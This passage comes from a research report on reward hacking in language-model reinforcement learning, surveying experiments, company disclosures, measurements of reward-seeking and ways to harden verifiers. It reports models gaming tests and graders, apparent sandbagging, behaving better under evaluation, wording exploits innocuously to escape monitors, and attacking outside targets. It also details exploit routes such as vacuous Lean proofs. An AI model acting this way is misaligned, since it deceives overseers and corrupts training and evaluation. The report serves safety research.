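Now suppose that the 10% consists of one kind of incorrect answer, which the verifier always accepts. That answer earns a reward of 1 every time, while a correct answer earns 0.8 on average. Training makes the incorrect answer more common, so the false positive rate rises from 10% toward 100%, and J falls from 0.7 for the base model toward −0.2. A developer could not predict this fall from the verifier's error rates measured before training.

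Wrong rejections don't reinforce themselves in this way. If a verifier always rejects one kind of correct answer, the policy stops producing it and uses other correct answers, if it has any. It loses variety and perhaps some ability, but no incorrect answer earns a higher reward. The sufficiency verifier, by contrast, accepted incorrect answers that were easy to produce, since citing another feature takes only a few words.

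Experiments on small tasks support this account. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic verifier errors in a simple task could slow learning, stop it early or make it collapse, and that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a small network on single-digit multiplication, where the probability of every possible answer can be calculated. Exploitation rose when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on more prompts, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

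Random errors are less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which randomly flipping up to 15% of rewards did little damage. Findings differ on which random errors are worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that wrong acceptances often do more damage than wrong rejections when J is the same, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics with the opposite result.

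*Rate or Fate?* also concludes that extra compute mostly helps when J is above zero, because the policy has more time to learn from a weak signal, and doesn't help when J is zero or below. This holds if J stays fixed. But if the policy can repeat an error that the verifier accepts, J can start above zero and fall below it during the run, so extra compute helps at first and then does harm. According to the paper, a KL penalty can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make a misleading verifier informative.

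### Exploits that training creates and exploits it inherits

An exploit that is common at the end of training may have been common at the start. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate exploits that grew during training from those that were already common. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes images and text, on questions that the model should answer if safe and refuse if unsafe. The reference judge was a much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters.

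Their hacking rate is the share of the trained model's outputs that this judge classes as exploitation. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counting only prompts where the trained model earned a higher proxy reward than its starting version. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are exploits, so the hacking rate is 40%. If the reward rose on 500 prompts and 250 of those outputs are exploits, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. When the newly rewarded failure rate is above the hacking rate, exploits make up a disproportionate share of the outputs that earned a higher reward.

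Yao and colleagues found this pattern in models with 2 and 32 billion parameters. It appeared both with an outcome-only reward, which scored the output's form and strongly favoured refusals, and with a reward that also compared answers to a reference. In the smallest model, the outcome-only reward rose while the judge's assessment steadily worsened, until 42.6% of outputs were exploits.

This is good evidence that the gains from training went toward exploits, but weaker evidence that training created those exploits, because the measure doesn't show whether the starting model's lower-scoring answer already failed in the same way. The judge also comes from the same family as the models it assessed.

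Larger models exploited both rewards less:

| Parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, reward that checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Even so, the judge rated 55% of the largest model's answers under the outcome-only reward as worse than those of its starting version.

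*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting model can matter. The policy had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target. It could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could pass by changing the target or disabling the test. A separate exact check, hidden from training, recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

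Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning, while the others got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, fewer than 200 (1.2%) of which contained exploits. The fine-tuned models almost never exploited the test at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to do so within 100 steps. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended with exploitation rates above 96%. Honest solving declined as exploitation grew. Llama 3.1 8B never learned the exploit, even after the same fine-tuning.

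A simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also shows that longer training with the same verifier can be harmless or harmful, depending on the initial policy. When the hacked share started at 10%, verifier acceptance and correctness both rose throughout. At 30%, correctness eventually fell while acceptance kept rising, and at 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

Ordinary performance tests may miss a growth in exploitation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes. The loopholes let models behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text to raise an automatic score, or alter a score field left open to them. The models often learned to use these loopholes, while their usual task scores sometimes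 held steady or improved.

The exploits transferred to other tasks in limited ways, and other models picked them up when fine-tuned on an exploiting model's outputs. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than copied ones. Because the games were designed to contain exploits, they are better evidence of what models can learn than of how often models learn to exploit in ordinary training.

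### Runs in which little happened

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, expected to elicit exploitation but mostly failed to do so. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a particular string in a comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. Each kind had its own flawed verifier. A secure verifier also scored the same code, and the gap between the two scores measured exploitation.

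EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. In the run it presents, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI could not elicit high rates of exploitation in any run within its budget unless the prompt explicitly asked the model to look for exploits. Even the small gap overstated the problem, because many of the supposed exploits were honest but buggy attempts that passed incomplete tests.

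Two other experiments ran longer than usual without exploitation growing. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, using a structured, graph-based reward. It doubled the usual training length to 2,000 steps and compared the reward with independent scores from GPT-4o. The two rose together, except that the independent score dipped slightly, from 3.6 to 3.5, after step 1,500.

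*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports coding runs in which exploitation appeared but stopped growing. Doubling the training on an easier set of problems from 400 to 800 steps left both the exploitation rate and performance nearly unchanged. The researchers concluded that easier problems had lowered the final exploitation rate rather than just delaying its rise.

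### Small scale, weak models or hidden exploits?

EleutherAI's result could reflect short runs, models too weak to find the exploits, or exploits too rare to be sampled often. Small scale alone doesn't prevent exploitation. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that sells training services, describes runs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that took under 30 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The company secretly rewarded stories about an ancient forest for containing a chosen word, and counted the steps until half of the stories contained it:

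| Hidden word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (48% at step 100) |

Rare words took longer to emerge during training, but all of them did. Similarly, some of EleutherAI's runs may have ended before the exploits became common. This analogy holds best for the simplest of the 26 exploits, because writing "Tuesday" is far easier than discovering that a grader can be fooled through its own inputs. *SimHack* (2026) also found that a higher initial rate of exploitation doesn't always lead to an earlier onset, defined as the step at which half of the rollouts exploit the reward. The learning rate, number of rollouts and order of tasks changed the onset even for the same starting model.

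Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI therefore suspects that Qwen models seldom try exploits unless asked, though this test used a larger Qwen model than the reinforcement learning runs did.

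Findings from the UK AI Security Institute fit the idea that discovery is a bottleneck. Golechha, Black and Bloom told open models about the vulnerabilities in a coding environment and asked the models not to use them, but the models still learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning. With these prompts, the models didn't have to search for exploits, whereas EleutherAI's models had to search using indirect hints.

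Honest success may also have kept the exploits rare. When Prime Intellect combined a hidden word with an explicit writing task, the word appeared in half of the outputs after 38 steps if the task was almost impossible, but after 77 steps if the model could steadily improve at it. EleutherAI chose Qwen 3 because it was fairly good at coding, so its models could earn much of their reward from correct programs. This agrees with the formula for pass/fail rewards, in which an exploit remains rare if honest solutions are common from the start.

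The null result probably occurred because the models rarely tried exploits and could often solve the tasks honestly, while the limited budget made any slow growth harder to see. This doesn't show that Qwen models are safe from exploitation in general, because two smaller Qwen models in the Countdown experiment learned to exploit the reward without any contaminated fine-tuning.

The experiments also disagree on the effect of model size. Exploitation fell with size in the multimodal runs, rose at about the same rate for all sizes in the Scale AI runs, and reached higher rates in the larger models in the Countdown runs with 1.2% contamination. Arunkumar and colleagues found that raising the initial score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 0.672 to 0.764 increased the damage from the sufficiency verifier from 0.017 to 0.087. A stronger model may solve more tasks legitimately, but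 it may also be better at carrying out an exploit.

### No curve against compute

All these experiments are much smaller than company training runs. The main Scale AI runs used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, and the 32-billion-parameter run used about 3,070. Arunkumar and colleagues ran their original experiment on a laptop, at about 75 minutes per run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU-hours on chips similar to the H100, 175 times as many as the main Scale AI runs and 33 times as many as the 32-billion-parameter run. The largest companies have since done even larger runs.

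These studies also plot exploitation against steps within a run, usually with one verifier and a fixed set of tasks, whereas scaling can change more than the number of steps. A company with ten times more compute may add harder tasks, use larger models and repair its verifiers along the way, and each of these changes can raise or lower the rate of exploitation.

None of these experiments shows how exploitation changes with compute at the scale of the leading companies, and their results can't be extrapolated to that scale. Measuring this would take several runs with different amounts of compute and a common reference score. Only those companies have large enough runs.

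## What have AI companies reported from their own training runs?

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published exploitation rates for runs of different sizes, but in the summer of 2026 both described problems they had found in their own training. Each company chose what to disclose, and most of the accounts give no rates. But they do cover the difficulty of keeping a large and growing stock of environments sound while training continues, which small experiments leave out.

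### Three days undone and a month-long freeze

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, tended to exploit its rewards, and that the company didn't notice until late in training. Anthropic then started building tools to catch such behaviour, beginning with a handful of classifiers. By 2026 it ran an automated review of every environment before and during a training run.

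In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of exploitation in the reinforcement learning run of Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic traces this behaviour to other environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

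A note to a reviewer might raise the reward wherever a language model grades the work, so a large run should find this general exploit early. The caveats look like ordinary overoptimization. A few are a fair sign of honesty, but a long list is mostly a way to collect the reward. Both behaviors were visible in the model's output, which made a rollback possible. The discovery came late with Sonnet 3.7, so a rollback could have discarded much more of the run.

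By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to decide on each flagged one. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 1,000 new environments are flawed, and an automated monitor catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound ones. The reviewers get 135 flags, of which about 70% are false, and someone who spends the day dismissing false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one. Anthropic has since tightened its criteria for dismissing a flag and wants to make the flags more precise.

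Anthropic also found in the same period that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing from the monitors that read that reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software around them, required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

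That figure counts environments with any serious defect, including broken tasks and faulty configurations, so it isn't an exploitation rate. An exploitable environment may also produce few exploits if the model can usually do the task honestly. Still, these environments were in the production mix after more than a year of work on monitoring. Anthropic says that environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to its models' misconduct.

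Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments it knew were exploitable, and concluded that substantial exploitation in training can lead to serious misconduct outside it.

In an earlier study with similar results, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models knowledge of exploits and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit their rewards, and their misconduct spread to other tasks. Because the models didn't have to discover the exploits themselves, the study is good evidence about what can happen once models learn to exploit their rewards, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training leads to this.

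### Does the model follow its grader?

A model that exploits one grader may have learned a single trick, or it may have learned more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Researchers call the general behaviour reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

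Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour follows:

1. Pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as whether Python code builds a list in one compact line (a list comprehension) or in a longer loop.
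2. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. Generate a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the first set and another copy on the second.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

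Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of such text. The documents describe what graders and users prefer but never how AI models behave, so they give the copies no behavior to imitate.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim there or recognize it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the difference between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

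The documents need two parties with opposite wishes because a first version with only one party failed. The team had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Documents in which graders and users want opposite things rule out this explanation.

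The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero.

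Højmark and colleagues express the gap in log-odds for their main results. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no. Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A four-point rise from 50% to 54% is 0.16 in log-odds, while one from 1% to 5% is 1.65.

Researchers tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had fine-tuned to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, one of four coding tests, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please.

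A second check used models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to exploit their rewards. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for Redwood's version, so the ordinary model already leaned toward its grader. The gap changed far less in a Kimi K2.5 model with similar training, which Redwood had independently judged to have absorbed the habit of exploiting rewards less deeply.

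### The gap widens during an o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then measured several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, with no safety training. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests and three choices of style. The gap between the grader and each other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, trended upward from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between parties other than the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the later, more capable checkpoints had simply absorbed documents of every kind better, all the gaps would have widened.

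The team also replaced the style choice with a moral one. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards task completion and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
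|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the columns is more reliable than the individual figures. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its level before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about promises made honesty more salient. At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the rate before fine-tuning.

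The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The model could therefore score high on an evaluation it recognized as a test of honesty, but that score would be weak evidence of how it behaves on a task where it expects a different reward.

Reward-seeking and reward exploitation can occur separately. A model may learn by rote to skip difficult tests without any notion of a grader, while a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as its grader rewards the right things. The rising gap suggests that each flaw in a grader had a growing influence on what the model did during the o3 run, but it doesn't show that exploitation rose.

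The result also comes from comparing stages of a single training run, so it can't show what a run with ten times the compute would do. The checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would get, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

Other models provide some weaker evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, the internal distinction between more and less exploitable environments grew during training. OpenAI tracks how often a model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded or monitored. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports a slight increase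 over training that varied by dataset, as OpenAI had reported for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these measure awareness of a grader, which doesn't always change behaviour.

### One model, three time horizons

Exploitation can also distort evaluations of finished models. In June, METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

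The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The spread is so wide because the cheating occurred on tasks that strongly affect the result. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Excluding the four cheating attempts gives 50%, but leaves only six tasks. Such exclusions left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

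METR considers none of the three methods' results a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models.

Counting all passes as successes, even those achieved by cheating, would give this model a time horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's standard method does. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

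OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Signs of improvement

The clearest statement that exploitation has declined is still Barber and Denain's remark that models became better at avoiding it over the previous year, roughly 2025. This is their own summary, and they give no measurement. The founder of a company that builds environments told them that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Models may therefore have exploited less partly because people had repaired the graders, so a decline wouldn't show that models would leave a flawed grader alone.

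Developers have published figures from their own tests, some of which use tasks with no legitimate solution, so that a pass can only be an exploit. The web page *Reward Hacking* reports such results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Later, after its models had reached real outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic simulated a security exercise that had no solution within its rules. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports how often models went beyond the target they had permission to act on when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's system card also compares two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks, which the company replayed with each model while an automated monitor flagged misconduct.

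| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
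| Security exercise with no permitted solution: severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Difficult or impossible task: went beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Replayed coding work: lower-severity flags | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% |
| Replayed coding work: higher-severity flags | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |

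The table has no figure for the more recent Claude Opus 5.5. Every row shows a fall, but only the first four measure reward exploitation in the narrow sense. The next two measure whether a model breaks the rules of a task to get a result. The flags cover several kinds of misconduct. OpenAI lists reward hacking among the categories that declined, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

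The first row is also less reliable than it looks. All four coding percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a sample of 40 attempts per condition. If so, the drop from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three attempts and could easily be chance. Anthropic had also rolled back Mythos Preview's training in February, so its lower rates may partly reflect that rollback.

The decline has also been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on its tests of reckless behaviour. Anthropic's later models did better, and the company thinks this is because of newer environments, including ones designed to train good conduct.

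### What a falling rate can hide

Companies change their tests between cards, so rates are comparable only within a row. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a new set of alignment tests and expanded the misconduct categories it tracks from 6 to 11. It warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Anthropic built its simulated exercise in response to the incidents, and earlier cards contain nothing equivalent.

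A test that a company builds around a known failure can also make a new model look better than it is, because the company has usually worked to remove that failure. OpenAI's 0% comes from such a test, modelled on an incident in which its earlier models attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulated security exercises, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

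A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In the replayed coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol at the second-highest severity level. That is reasonable evidence of a real improvement on ordinary coding work, though this check can't account for awareness that never appears in the written reasoning.

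Apollo Research was more doubtful about its own tests of Astra. At one of the highest reasoning settings, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given those rates and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The publication Transformer quoted someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI as being "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on some safety-related tasks.

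Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also catch fewer exploits when the model describes them in more innocent terms. OpenAI found that on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe a workaround openly as bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described it as ordinary reorganization of the code into modules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

METR had raised this possibility before Astra's release. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that no test before release can settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

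## Could better verifiers remove the problem?

A verifier that never accepted wrong work would leave a policy nothing to exploit. If a policy passed 95% of the time, at least 95% of its rollouts would be correct, however far it had moved from its base model. Logicians call such a verifier sound. A sound verifier may still reject good work, which wastes rollouts and can narrow the policy's range of solutions.

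The best-known statement of this optimism is the AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. His law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he expected AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considered a task easy to verify when, among other things, people agree on what a good answer is and checks are quick, easy to run many times and closely tied to quality. People can often make verification easier by doing work in advance, such as writing a test suite that can check any number of attempts.

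Wei's law is about how readily models improve. The stronger claim that exploitation disappears also requires the verifier to be sound. *DAPO* assumed this of its verifier, a rule that compares integers, when it argued for dropping the KL penalty. Most verifiers are only nearly sound, and small error rates matter more than they appear to.

### How often a verifier can be wrong

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and only two are correct. The verifier accepts both correct attempts and rejects 97 of the 98 wrong ones. It catches about 99% of wrong answers, but a third of the attempts it rewards are still wrong.

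Let c be the share of attempts that are correct and accepted, and w the share that are wrong but accepted. The wrong share of rewarded attempts is then w / (c + w), and it stays below 1% only if w is less than c/99. For c = 2%, that means wrong acceptances on at most 0.02% of attempts, about fifty times fewer than in the example. The same arithmetic for other success rates gives:

| Attempts that are correct | Most wrong acceptances allowed, as a share of all attempts | Verifier may accept one wrong attempt in |
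|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 891 |
| 2% | 0.02% | 4,851 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 98,901 |

Harder tasks require sounder verifiers. Under the formula for pass/fail rewards, training doesn't change the mix of passing outputs. A policy that starts in the third row with a 1% rate of wrong acceptances would therefore end up passing nearly always but being wrong a third of the time.

Checking that a verifier meets the standard is also laborious. A developer who examined 15,000 attempts and found no wrong acceptances could be 95% confident that the rate of wrong acceptances was below 0.02%. This check requires a reference score that is almost never wrong, and the result holds only for the policy that made those attempts, because the policy makes different attempts after more training.

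A developer can loosen the requirement by leaving out tasks that the policy almost never solves. At a 50% success rate, a verifier can accept one wrong attempt in 99 and still meet the 1% target. But the policy has the most to gain from finding real solutions to the hard tasks that this leaves out.

### Proofs that a program checks

Formal proof comes closest to a sound verifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. An argument with a gap fails however persuasive it is, and stylistic habits that raise a reward model's score don't help.

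Google DeepMind used this check as the reward when training AlphaProof to write Lean proofs for a very large set of formal statements. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days of computing.

The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement. It can't tell whether the statement means what its writer intended. Suppose a translator wants a theorem about negative numbers but declares n as a natural number, a type that starts at zero:

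```lean
theorem about_negatives (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is below zero, so the assumption is impossible. Anything follows from it, including the claim that n equals n + 1, and the kernel accepts the proof. A policy that trains on many mistranslated statements could learn to look for impossible assumptions before trying the mathematics.

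The software around the kernel can also fail. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so a grader that looks only for errors would reward an empty proof. A careful grader must also reject proofs that add their own axioms and prevent the policy from changing the statement. These checks are easy to write, and with them in place, most of the remaining risk is in the statements.

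The method can extend to programs. The patch that special-cased the list 1, 2, 3, 4 passed its test, but it doesn't return the median of every list, so nobody could prove that it does. Before attempting such a proof, someone would have to write down what the median function should do, including for an empty list, which takes a few lines. For a web shop or a data pipeline, much of the work of building the software is deciding what it should do, and writing a formal specification would mean deciding all of it in advance.

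### Test suites under attack

Most code training uses tests, which check only a handful of cases. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such tests accept wrong work. The main sample came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Human developers had screened the benchmark before its release.

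Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, write incorrect patches intended to pass each task's tests. A task counted as exploitable if at least one wrong patch passed. On the first try, 9 of 49 tasks were exploitable. After two more rounds, in which the model saw how its earlier patches had failed, the count rose to 14, or 28.5%. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training, 4 of the 16 tasks with usable results were exploitable after a single try.

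The samples are small, with 95% intervals of about 18% to 42% for 14 of 49 and about 10% to 50% for 4 of 16. All 14 exploitable tasks came from two projects. The figures also depend on the attacker, and a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably break more tasks.

To see whether this matters in practice, Rajan compared the published results of 134 model submissions on the exploitable and the sturdier tasks. Pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings, and 123 of the 134 submissions showed a gap in that direction. Rajan reads this as a sign that models do produce wrong patches that pass. But differences in difficulty may still explain some of the gap. It was 26 points before the adjustment, so rough ratings already explained almost half of it, and finer ones might explain more. All 134 submissions also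 share the same 49 tasks, so the large number of submissions doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

A developer with thousands of tasks needs a score for each one. Rajan's combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35·V + 0.30·(1 − H) + 0.20·F + 0.15·D

V is how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, H is the share of attack patches that pass, F is how well a language model's verdicts agree with the test results, and D is an estimate of how learnable the task is, based on other models' pass rates. A task that scores above 0.70 stays in the training set, one between 0.40 and 0.70 goes to repair, and one below 0.40 is removed. Rajan chose the weights by judgement. A task with V = 0.9, H = 1/3, F = 0.8 and D = 0.6 scores 0.77 and stays, although a third of the attacks on it succeed. In the audit, 38 of 50 tasks stayed and 12 didn't, so at least two of the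 14 exploitable tasks stayed. H alone would be a safer filter for reducing exploitation.

The repair procedure uses a language model to write a new test that would catch the exploit. A second model then judges whether the test would work. This seemed to fix 10 of 11 tasks, but when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked. Six failed on the correct solution, for instance because the test required a function to do the opposite of what it does. The judge's reasoning about what the tests would check was plausible, but it missed these errors.

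Rajan then added a gate that first runs every new test on the correct solution. It rejected 65 of 105 tests. With the gate and retries, the procedure fixed 9 of the 11 tasks; without retries, it would have fixed 3. The figure of 9 still depends partly on the judge's opinion, because the gate checks only that a correct patch passes, and the judge decides whether the exploit would fail. Running each new test on the exploit as well would show whether it fails.

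Money is a minor obstacle to auditing and repairing the tests for tasks that cost hundreds of dollars or more to build. Rajan's audit cost about 12 cents per task in model fees and the repair about 33 cents, not counting computing on Rajan's own machine. A bigger limit is that a repaired test blocks only the exploits that someone has found. Rajan doesn't claim that training on repaired tasks produces better models, and testing that would take a separate experiment. SWE-ABS, a related project that Rajan cites, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected about a fifth of the agent patches that had passed the original ones.

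OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found a different fault, tests that reject correct solutions. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The share among the other 362 is probably lower, since flawed tests are one reason models fail. OpenAI also reported flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had regarded as a better measure.

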